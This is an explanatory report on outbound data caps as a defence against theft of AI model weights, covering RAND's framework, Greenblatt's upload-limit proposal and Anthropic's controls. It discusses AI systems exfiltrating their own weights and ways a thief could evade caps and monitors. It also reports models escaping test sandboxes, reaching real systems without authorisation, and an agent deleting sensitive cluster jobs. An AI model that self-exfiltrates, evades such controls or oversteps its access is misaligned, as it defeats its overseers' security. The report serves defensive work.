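# Limits on outbound data from servers that hold AI model weights, and what they cost in throughput

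## Why the size of model weights makes an outbound data cap useful

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. An egress cap limits how fast data may leave the servers that hold the weights. Security researchers have proposed such caps as a defence against theft, and at least one AI developer uses them. The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more, while the text it sends to users takes up far less space, so a narrow enough link could carry the text and still make stealing the weights take months or years.

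*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, explains why thieves would want the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs, along with the data collection and research. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might infer it from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND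 counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, pointing to Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### How long a theft takes

The size of the file is the number of parameters (a parameter is one learned number) times the bytes that each of them occupies. Take a model with a trillion parameters, roughly the scale of the largest models that companies publish for anyone to download. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, it fills two terabytes. At 8 bits it fills one, and at 4 bits half of one. One terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, makes a convenient unit for the arithmetic:

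theft time = size of the weights ÷ rate of the link

A thief can seldom use the whole link, because legitimate traffic already occupies part of it and a sudden jump to full capacity would stand out. If the thief can fill only a fraction of the permitted traffic without anyone noticing (the usable share), the time needed to copy the weights at the full permitted rate must be divided by that fraction.

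| Permitted outbound rate | Time to move 1 TB, whole link | Time to move 1 TB, usable share of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 250 years |

The top row is an ordinary speed for a data-centre connection. The fourth is slower than most home broadband but can still carry text for many readers. RAND assumed that a person can read at most about 100 bits per second. At that rate, a 1 Mbit/s link could supply ten thousand people with text as fast as they could read it. Real services need more, since much of what models write goes to software rather than to readers. A cap is still worth considering because serving text takes much less data than copying the weights.

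The rate in the formula has to be the total for all outbound traffic. A hundred servers limited to 100 Mbit/s each can together send 10 Gbit/s, so an intruder who controls all of them can again copy out the weights in 13 minutes. The limit should therefore apply at the boundary where the connections meet. Otherwise, the operator has to add up the limits on each machine and judge whether the total is low enough.

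### Rate caps, upload budgets and allow-lists

A rate cap limits how many bits can leave per second. It is simple to enforce, for example with a slow cable, but it doesn't limit the total that leaves over time. A 1 Mbit/s link can let out almost four terabytes in a year, enough for three copies of a one-terabyte model if nobody intervenes.

An upload budget limits the total number of bytes that may leave, over a month or over the model's whole life. With a lifetime budget of 10 gigabytes, a thief can get at most one percent of a one-terabyte file, no matter how long the theft goes on. Unlike a tight rate cap, a budget also allows bursts, so a researcher can fetch a large result at once and then send nothing for a week. However, someone has to keep a trustworthy count of the bytes sent and decide what happens if the budget runs out while the service is still running. The two controls overlap,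 since a rate held for a fixed period amounts to a budget, and RAND states its limits as a percentage of the weights' size per year.

An allow-list lets servers connect only to certain addresses, but it does not limit how much data they send. It works well for a training cluster that needs to reach only a handful of machines, and poorly for a public service, whose customers may connect from anywhere and may include the thief. Even a short list fails if an intruder controls a permitted destination or can pass data through it. For instance, a cloud storage provider on the list may rent space to anybody. An allow-list is therefore useful alongside a cap because it reduces the number of channels to monitor, but it does not lengthen the theft time by itself.

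### What a cap does against an intruder, an insider or the model

An outbound data cap is meant to limit what attackers can take after they get past the measures that should keep them off the server. An outsider who exploits an unpatched program to gain full administrative control of a server holding the weights can read the file, switch off the monitoring software and delete the logs on that machine. They can also change the cap if it is a setting on that server, so it survives only if something outside the server enforces it, such as a switch or a deliberately slow cable that the server's administrator cannot reconfigure. The intruder can then read the weights but cannot send them out any faster. For its upper security levels, RAND similarly advises designers not to trust software or general-purpose hardware at security-critical points, and to build the critical assumption into specialised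 hardware instead.

Encryption and passwords do little to stop an employee with legitimate access to the keys, but an outbound cap limits how much data anyone can send. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, calls for developers to harden every interface to the weights against copying, including those their own staff use, and lists throughput limits as one way to do so. However, an insider who administers the network can raise the cap. RAND's remedy is to require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code.

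An AI system could also steal its own weights. A newsletter post, *Securing AI from exfiltration*, lists an AI system that copies itself out and spreads as a threat alongside theft by a hostile state. An AI system that can run code inside the data centre is in some ways like an insider. Its weights have to be on the machines where it works, so operators can't simply keep it away from them. A 1 Mbit/s link would still slow it as much as any other thief, since moving a terabyte through it takes 93 days.

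An outbound data cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and carrying a full one to the car park in ten minutes moves data at about 13 Gbit/s. RAND's framework addresses this with guards and sweeps for unauthorised devices at the middle security level, and a ban on phones and USB sticks near the weights at the next level up. At the top level, any storage device leaving the room may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. A cap around the data centre also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. In the talk *Security*, the senior director of the SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a security standard from RAND's framework, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

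An outbound data cap protects model weights because they are large, but it does not protect smaller secrets. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the point to the know-how behind better models, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A cap also does not stop distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on the model's ordinary answers, because the cap is designed to let those answers through.

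### What the delay is worth

If stealing the weights takes 93 days, the delay helps only a defender who notices the intrusion before then. But according to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that hide in a network, go undiscovered for years.

A rough model shows how much the protection from a cap depends on monitoring. Suppose the defender has a 1 percent chance each day of detecting the outflow, independent of other days. A thief who needs 93 days then finishes undetected about 39 percent of the time. A thief who can use only a tenth of the cap needs two and a half years, and finishes undetected about once in eleven thousand attempts. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1 percent, the thief's chances of success rise to 91 percent and 40 percent. The independence assumption favors the defender, since an intruder who can evade the monitoring on the first day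 will probably evade it on the fiftieth as well. A longer theft gives the monitoring more chances to detect it, but those chances are worth little if the monitoring can't detect the method used.

The cap makes monitoring easier. At 10 Gbit/s, a theft may be over before an analyst opens the first alert. Under a tight cap, the thief has to send data steadily for weeks and hide it in traffic too small to conceal an extra terabyte. RAND calls for automated detection of jumps in throughput, changes in traffic patterns, unusually long connections and more output than a human could read. At a higher security level, it calls for every communication to match one of a small set of well-understood behaviours, with an alert for anything else.

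A defender who notices the theft can cut the link, leaving the thief with only a fragment of the weights. RAND found it unclear whether 1 percent of the weights would be useful, but warned that a quarter might provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which only some parts of the network process each token. Thieves can also shrink the weights before sending them, so RAND advises setting limits as though the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. A tenfold reduction would cut the 93 days to about nine.

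The alternative is to rely less on detection and set the cap so low that the model would lose its value before the theft finished. At 10 kbit/s, even a file a tenth the size would take two and a half years to copy out, and by then the model may be well behind the leading ones. This defence is more robust, but it interferes with legitimate traffic sooner.

### What RAND recommends at each level

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should stop. The levels are cumulative, and RAND offers them as benchmarks for calibration, not as a binding standard.

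| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Limits on outbound data in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A low output limit, as one of several ways to give staff access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on every continuous connection, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year |
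| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network with at most 50 GB leaving per month, or specialised hardware that cannot output the weights |

A developer can meet RAND's SL3 standard in three ways, only one of which requires a limit on total output. The first is an interface that offers only narrow functions checked by the security team, such as taking in text and returning tokens, which is how a public chatbot would qualify. The second is to have researchers work in a room with a computer cut off from every network. The third is to let researchers run any code on a server whose total output stays low, for example under 1 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes per hour, about 890 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take 285 years to get out.

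RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. This quota roughly meets the 1 percent target for a single account, but not for all 50 together. Thieves who took over every account and used its full quota could copy 60 percent of a terabyte of weights in a year, and all of it in 20 months.

SL4 extends the limit to all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world, and moves it into hardware, for example with limited-bandwidth cables. At 5 percent a year, a full copy takes 20 years. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

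The SL5 cap is looser than the SL4 cap for most models. It allows 50 gigabytes a month, or a terabyte in 20 months, which is twelve times the SL4 allowance for a one-terabyte model. The two limits are close only for a model of about ten terabytes. But the SL5 cap applies to a network with no standing connection to the outside, where several people must review and approve each export, so security depends much less on the cap.

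The summary of the RAND report lists physical bandwidth limits among longer-term efforts against the most capable attackers, which might take around five years. Its urgent priorities include hardening the interfaces to the weights, centralising the copies and reducing the number of people with access. In 2024 RAND also considered Security Level 5 (SL5) unattainable for the time being. The SL5 Task Force, on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, likewise says that current best practice at leading developers falls short of it. RAND has since become more hopeful. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could build such facilities for running trained models with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

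The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an "incredibly useful prevention tool" that would barely disturb legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. The SL4 example suggests why experts could sincerely hold either view. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 percent of the weights a year comes to about 12.7 kbit/s, or some 400 tokens per second at four bytes per token. That could be enough for a research group but not for a chatbot with millions of users, unless its operator compressed the text or spread the service over many protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights to defend.

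## Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal to limit total uploads

RAND's strictest output limits suit a research group better than a public chatbot, but Greenblatt (2024) argued in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* that a developer could perhaps limit total uploads from the servers holding its most capable model and still sell access to the public. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the same essay on its blog as *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt's premise is that a developer's best model may, over its lifetime, produce text comparable in size to its weights. If so, the developer could set a lifetime upload limit high enough to serve customers but too low for an intruder to copy out the weights, even one who controlled every server.

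### Why a model's output might be no larger than its weights

Greenblatt's argument starts from how developers spend money on computing. They pay for training once, but they pay to run a model for every token it processes. If a model processed thousands of times more tokens in service than in training, running it would cost far more than training it, and the developer would probably have done better to train a more capable model. Greenblatt therefore expected a developer's most powerful model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training, and perhaps far fewer.

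The next step relates training tokens to model size. For dividing a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text, the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore train on 20 trillion tokens. Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens a model processes in service might be of similar size to its number of parameters. Most of those tokens are input, such as instructions and documents, and use none of the upload budget.

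These steps leave a wide range. If a trillion-parameter model processes as many tokens in service as in training, and a tenth of them are output, it produces 2 trillion tokens, or two per parameter. At the top of Greenblatt's range, it produces 200 per parameter. A token takes about two bytes if the server sends its number in the model's vocabulary instead of its text, and a parameter takes one byte at 8 bits. The output is therefore 4 to 400 times the size of the weights, so keeping total uploads below the size of the weights requires strong compression of the text.

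The argument applies only to a developer's best model. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws, because a small model is cheap to run, and use it to generate many more tokens than it has parameters. Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5-turbo as a probable example and accepted that his scheme would protect such models less well or at a higher cost.

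### The estimate for GPT-6

To show that the limit could be practical, Greenblatt estimated the figures for GPT-6, meaning a hypothetical model two generations after GPT-4. He assumed that GPT-4's weights compress to about a terabyte and that each generation uses 100 times as much computing for training. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, that means ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text per generation. The compressed weights would take up 10 terabytes for GPT-5 and 100 terabytes, or 10^14 bytes, for GPT-6.

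For the output, he imagined GPT-6 producing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, which makes 8 × 10^14 tokens. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, the books would take up a tenth as much space as the weights:

8 × 10^14 tokens × 0.1 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 10^13 bytes

He later added a check based on real traffic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had claimed that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 accounted for a tenth of those words, it produced around 2 trillion tokens in six months. Tenfold growth with each generation would give 200 trillion tokens for GPT-6, a quarter of the figure for the books.

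The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic. At one bit per token, the books take up as much space as the weights, and at two bytes per token they take up 16 times as much. He also reported a small experiment in which compression got below one bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. A thief who could shrink the weights by another factor of ten would also remove the margin.

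### What never has to leave the inner data centre

Greenblatt's design divides the service between two sites. The inner data centre holds the weights and generates the answers, while the outer one deals with customers and has no copy of the weights. A request passes through them in four steps:

1. The outer data centre gives the customer's request a number and sends both inwards, with a random seed if the answer involves chance.
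2. The inner data centre generates the answer and compresses it with the help of a weaker model.
3. The inner data centre sends back only the compressed answer and the request's number.
4. The outer data centre, which runs the same weaker model, restores the full text and passes it to the customer.

The compression works because the weaker model can predict much of the stronger model's answer, and predictable text takes very few bits to send. Since the weaker model runs outside the protected site, it has to be one whose theft the developer could accept, such as an open model or one from an earlier generation. For GPT-5, Greenblatt suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The method takes extra computing because the weaker model has to process every answer twice, once at each site. Customers may also see text arrive in bursts, because Greenblatt proposed sending about ten tokens at a time for a batch of,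 say, 128 requests, so that message labels would use less of the upload limit.

Much of what the model generates can also stay at the inner site. Reasoning models produce long intermediate text before they answer, and customers often don't need to see it. Some services generate several candidate answers and deliver only the best one. Greenblatt would have the developer store the hidden text at the inner site and send it out only if a monitoring AI system flagged it for review. With agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, a later step may refer to earlier hidden text, so the inner site has to keep that text and label it.

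The developer's own researchers can also use a lot of output. Greenblatt proposed an intermediate data centre next to the inner one, where approved researchers would work on machines with their own upload limit. Much research data never has to leave a local network. He also suggested subsidising heavy outside users to work there.

Recent figures suggest that moving outside users would save little. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026). OpenAI (2025) put the traffic on its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, at 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 260 trillion a month. The top user's consumption is less than 0.05% of that.

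Moving the developer's own staff would save more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on tokens. At the average market price that ITPro gives for September 2026, 99 cents per million, that buys about 600 million tokens. A thousand such researchers would process 18 trillion tokens a month, about 7 percent of the 2025 API traffic.

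### Counting the bytes on one cable

Greenblatt, who stressed that he was not a security expert, sketched a data centre designed so that the bytes leaving it could be counted. It has thick concrete walls, a metal enclosure to block radio signals and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. After training starts, only people may leave the building, and guards search and scan them on the way out. Staff work in groups of five whose members watch one another.

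Optical splitters would copy the signal on the outgoing fibre to several separate monitoring systems that count the data sent, so an intruder would have to defeat all of them to hide a theft. Some of the counters could come from a different manufacturing process, in case the usual hardware had a back door. The counters would need no internet connection, since staff could read the count from an attached display. The outgoing cable would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly even if every counter failed. One-way cables could perhaps carry the much larger inbound traffic.

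Counting bytes misses data that an intruder encodes in other ways, such as in the timing of messages. Greenblatt thought developers could keep such leaks negligible, but perhaps only if the computers operating the cable remained secure. The design might therefore need more than one trustworthy counter, which makes it less likely to hold once an intruder controls every computer inside.

Regularly reshuffling the model's weights would also make a slow theft harder. Operators can reorder the neurons in a transformer, the standard design for language models, without changing its answers. After a reshuffle, newly copied pieces would not fit with those a thief had copied earlier. The thief would have to undo every shuffle without attracting attention or use much more of the upload budget.

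### How likely Greenblatt thought it was to work

Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that developers could, at relatively low cost, use the scheme to force attackers into physical theft, such as carrying the weights out on a drive. He estimated about a 60 percent chance that serious effort to compress outputs and restrict uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about and discussing the topic, and no expert had reviewed the essay.

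Even with a perfect upload limit, an intruder who has taken over the servers could run the model there without monitoring. Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than theft but still a serious problem. The intruder could also train a smaller imitation of the model inside the data centre and smuggle that out. Greenblatt thought this was not clearly easier than training a model elsewhere, and would be hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for a while.

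### Whether the ratio still holds in 2026

Greenblatt's main uncertainty was the ratio of output to parameters, and he noted that developers have the figures needed to settle it. They seldom publish the traffic of individual models, but some publish totals, which have grown quickly. Google (2025) reported that customers were processing 7 billion tokens a minute with its models through direct API use. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gave a figure of 10 billion, and its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gave 16 billion. By October 2026 the figure had reached nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

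The API carries only part of the traffic. The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply* gives a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across Google's products in 2026, about 330 times as many as two years earlier.

Weights seem to have grown far less than Greenblatt assumed. In a comment on a post by Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026), *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a reader cited Elon Musk for the sizes of xAI's models: 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4, and 6 trillion for Grok-5. At 8 bits per parameter, Grok-5 would be 6 terabytes, compared with the 100 terabytes Greenblatt assumed for GPT-6. Developers also replace flagship models quickly, which reduces each model's total output. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 and the first Gemini 3.5 model about half a year later. However,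 developers may keep serving an older model after its successor appears.

Google's API traffic in October 2026 is about 46 trillion tokens a day. For a rough comparison, suppose that a tenth of those tokens are output and that each model stays in service for six months. Suppose also that a flagship model with 3 trillion parameters handles a tenth of the traffic and a cheap model with 100 billion parameters handles half.

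| Model | Size of weights | Lifetime output | Output at 2 bytes per token | Output at 1 bit per token | Output at 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's GPT-6 | 100 TB | 800 trillion tokens | 1,600 TB | 100 TB | 10 TB |
| Assumed flagship | 3 TB | 83 trillion tokens | 166 TB | 10 TB | 1 TB |
| Assumed cheap model | 0.1 TB | 415 trillion tokens | 830 TB | 52 TB | 5 TB |

The assumed flagship produces about 28 tokens per parameter, which is within the wide range that follows from Greenblatt's premises but is not the rough equality he hoped for. At about 0.3 bits per token, its output would be as large as its weights, so the budget works only if the output compresses further. The cheap model produces more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. Even at 0.1 bits per token, its output is 50 times the size of its weights, so a lifetime budget would not protect it. The flagship would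 also need its own boundary, because the cheap model's traffic through a shared one would force the developer to set a limit too high to protect the flagship.

The real ratios could easily be several times higher or lower. Google's API accounted for only about a fifth of its tokens in the spring of 2026, so a flagship that also serves Search or the Gemini app could produce far more text than the table assumes. But possibly less than a tenth of the tokens have to leave the servers. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that the API calls and agents of about 20 people working on AI safety took in roughly 20 times as much data as they sent back.

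Greenblatt has since said that the strategy looks somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, moved towards smaller models and spent more computing on running them. He added that this matters less than it might seem, since much of that computing produces reasoning tokens, which users don't typically need to receive.

### The terabyte-a-day objection

The problem looks worse for a large provider. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights take up about a terabyte. If the limit were just high enough for that traffic, a thief who used the whole allowance could copy the weights in about a day.

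Their estimate starts from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. It reported about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or a trillion a day. They assumed half of these were output, though they thought the true share was probably lower, and guessed that OpenAI produces about four times as much as OpenRouter. However, they converted a trillion tokens at two bytes each into 500 gigabytes, when the correct figure is 2 terabytes. Corrected, their assumptions give 4 terabytes a day, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in six hours. If only a tenth of the tokens are output, the total falls to 0.8 terabytes a day. OpenAI's figure of 6 billion API tokens a minute gives 1.7 terabytes a day if a tenth are output, without counting ChatGPT. One or two terabytes a day is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2025, despite the error.

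Google's total is larger, at about 21 terabytes a day if output makes up a tenth of its 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. The reader who cited Musk guessed that Google might serve its models from ten data centres, which would mean about 2 terabytes a day from each. A thief who broke into only one of them would face that site's lower limit.

The one-day figure also assumes that the thief can use the whole link. Another commenter suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The commenter argued that the amount a thief can take depends on how much spare capacity the limit leaves for traffic peaks and how long an obvious attack can continue. If the limit is twice the average traffic, a thief could send a terabyte a day through the spare half without displacing any customer's answer. But this would double the daily total, and Greenblatt's counters would show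 the increase.

To stay within the normal total, the thief has to replace or alter real traffic. In 2024, Greenblatt thought that even an intruder with deep control of the data centres would struggle to fake a huge amount of customer traffic over a long period. The alternative is to hide data in answers to real customers, who may notice if the quality drops, so the thief could probably use only a small fraction of the upload limit. If the limit is one terabyte a day and the weights take up one terabyte, the theft would take ten days using a tenth of the limit, or 100 days using a hundredth.

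An intruder who did not care about being noticed might block all customer traffic and use the whole upload limit to steal the weights. With a limit of one terabyte a day, if operators cut the connection within two hours, the intruder would have at most about 83 gigabytes, a twelfth of a one-terabyte model.

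## Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls and other developers' commitments

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began using a control related to the upload limit Greenblatt had proposed. It limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold Anthropic's model weights. Anthropic introduced it with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a tier of protection in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as their dangerous capabilities grow.

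Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed the stronger protections, but could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. It kept the option of returning to the lower tier. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

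### What was in force in May 2025 and what Anthropic expected

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, many of which follow practices already established by other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic described the bandwidth limit as more unusual and experimental, and called the version then in force "preliminary". The limit restricted the flow of data out of the environments that held the model weights, and security systems could block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggested theft.

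Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. The limits in May 2025 were evidently not yet that low. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the bandwidth limit was a step towards this.

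Anthropic did not publish the rate, and under the limit it describes, a terabyte could take minutes or months to leave. Anthropic may have withheld the rate because a thief who knew it could stay just below it, but without that figure outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

The effect on staff is also unclear. Anthropic did not say whether the limit slowed researchers down or which transfers had to change. It said that one set of controls had not significantly reduced engineering speed, but it was referring to new rules for reviewing code. It did report that, to limit outbound traffic, it first had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

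### Two-person approval and other companion controls

A bandwidth limit only matters once someone can read the weights, and several other controls are meant to prevent that. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs another person's approval.

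Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Every change must be cryptographically signed, and some need extra reviews. If the bandwidth limit's settings are stored in such a repository, an insider could not quietly raise the limit alone. Employees' devices can run only approved software, which blocks much ordinary malware.

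Anthropic acknowledged that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, and listed reducing them among its next steps. It did not say whether the bandwidth limit had any. An exception that allowed even one unrestricted connection from the servers that hold the weights would let a thief avoid the limit.

### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its scope excludes some of the most capable attackers.

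| Kind of attacker | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| States | Broad campaigns that use known techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Outside groups | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
| Insiders | Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Employees who have that access or can request it, and insiders whom a state has compromised |

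Anthropic left out the strongest outside groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

Anthropic changed its policy's wording on insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the new protections. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. In this policy, "sophisticated" refers to a person's access, not skill, so it covers a junior engineer who can request an hour on a server that processes weights but not an expert hacker in another department. RAND's third security level, by contrast, should usually stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

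Outsiders and insiders are hard to separate in practice, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. To protect the weights from those groups, Anthropic has to defend against misused insider accounts anyway.

### The policy rewrite and the 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's policy did not require a bandwidth limit. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of 17 kinds of security safeguards it planned for ASL-3, ranging from vetted hardware suppliers to decoy model-weight files. The list did not include a limit on outbound data rates, and the ASL-3 Security Standard in force in May 2025 did not mention one either. Anthropic could therefore have loosened or dropped the limit without breaking its policy, as long as its other controls still met the general aim.

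In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and introduced Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. In the first report, Anthropic called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". It kept ASL-3 as a tier and still excluded much the same attackers from its scope, explaining that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

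The February report lists egress bandwidth controls first among ten notable safeguards for the weights. According to Anthropic, these network-level limits slow any attempt to copy out the "multi-terabyte" weights and make it easier to detect. The report no longer calls the limits "preliminary", which may mean that Anthropic had tightened them, but the new description is also more modest than the 2025 goal.

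In April 2026 Anthropic repeated this description, again without giving a number, in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic noted that the model sometimes had relatively sensitive internal access, which increased the risk of exposing data. The table of excluded attackers does not list AI systems that try to copy their own weights, though the bandwidth limit also applies to them.

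The second Risk Report, published in August 2026, again lists egress limits among ten controls, according to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six, so readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limit has exceptions or what the rate is.

In the August report, Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot reliably stop state attackers with new attack methods, and claims that no other leading developer can either. It expects the problem to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as training an imitation on its answers.

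Anthropic's policy, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes a plan for stronger security. By the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research, the company intends to have completed ambitious security research projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers in the world. It also recommends that the whole industry protect weights even from malicious insiders with high levels of access, whom ASL-3 does not cover.

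### Blocking outbound connections by default

In 2026 Anthropic added a second kind of limit on outbound traffic by setting its computing clusters to block all such traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The change was part of a security effort that began in early April, when Anthropic judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

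A default block works like an allow-list. It leaves fewer connections to watch but does not limit how much data passes through the approved ones, so it complements the bandwidth limit but cannot replace it.

Anthropic reported moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a wider security effort. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort also included removing standing access to weights and retiring old infrastructure, so these details do not show how much staff time the outbound block alone took or how much delay it caused.

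A block that relies on software can fail. Anthropic's post refers to an incident at OpenAI in which models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic's own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents where internet access had mistakenly been left open in a third-party test environment. A cap or block on Anthropic's own clusters would not have prevented these incidents, because the models' commands ran on the testers' machines. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to run cyber evaluations in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API.

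### How long Anthropic has taken to notice problems

The value of the delay depends on how quickly Anthropic would notice a theft. According to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest of the three incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

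Another incident, described by rud.is, also began in April. Contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for roughly two weeks. Anthropic was slow to detect the incident but contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The two incidents give a rough scale for the limits Anthropic might need, although neither was a theft of weights and Anthropic probably watches its weight servers more closely than it watched a contractor's platform or a tester's machines. Copying a full terabyte takes more than two weeks if the total outbound rate stays below about 6.6 Mbit/s, and more than three months if it stays below about 1 Mbit/s. For a three-terabyte model, the limits are three times as high.

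The August report also describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. No automated monitoring covered the agent, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. Someone copying weights slowly would not leave such an obvious sign, so the alarm on outbound traffic has to work even where monitoring of AI agents has gaps.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

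OpenAI described blocking outbound traffic by default before Anthropic did. In a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure, it wrote that its research environment could send traffic only to a predefined list of internet destinations. More than one person also had to approve access to the stored weights. The post gives no limit on how much data could go to the listed destinations.

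The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security broadly in line with RAND's levels. The recommended level rises with a model's capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes hardware limits on outbound data, so the framework, read strictly, would eventually require a cap. But it doesn't specify a cap or rate, and Google could argue that other controls provide equivalent protection.

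Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. If a model reaches the framework's highest risk level, Meta commits to stopping development, restricting access to a few experts and protecting the model from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, and an outbound cap would serve no purpose for those. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI claimed its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it did not mention outbound limits.

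| Developer | Date of statement | Rate cap | Default block on outbound connections | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 to August 2026 | Yes | Yes, on its computing clusters | None |
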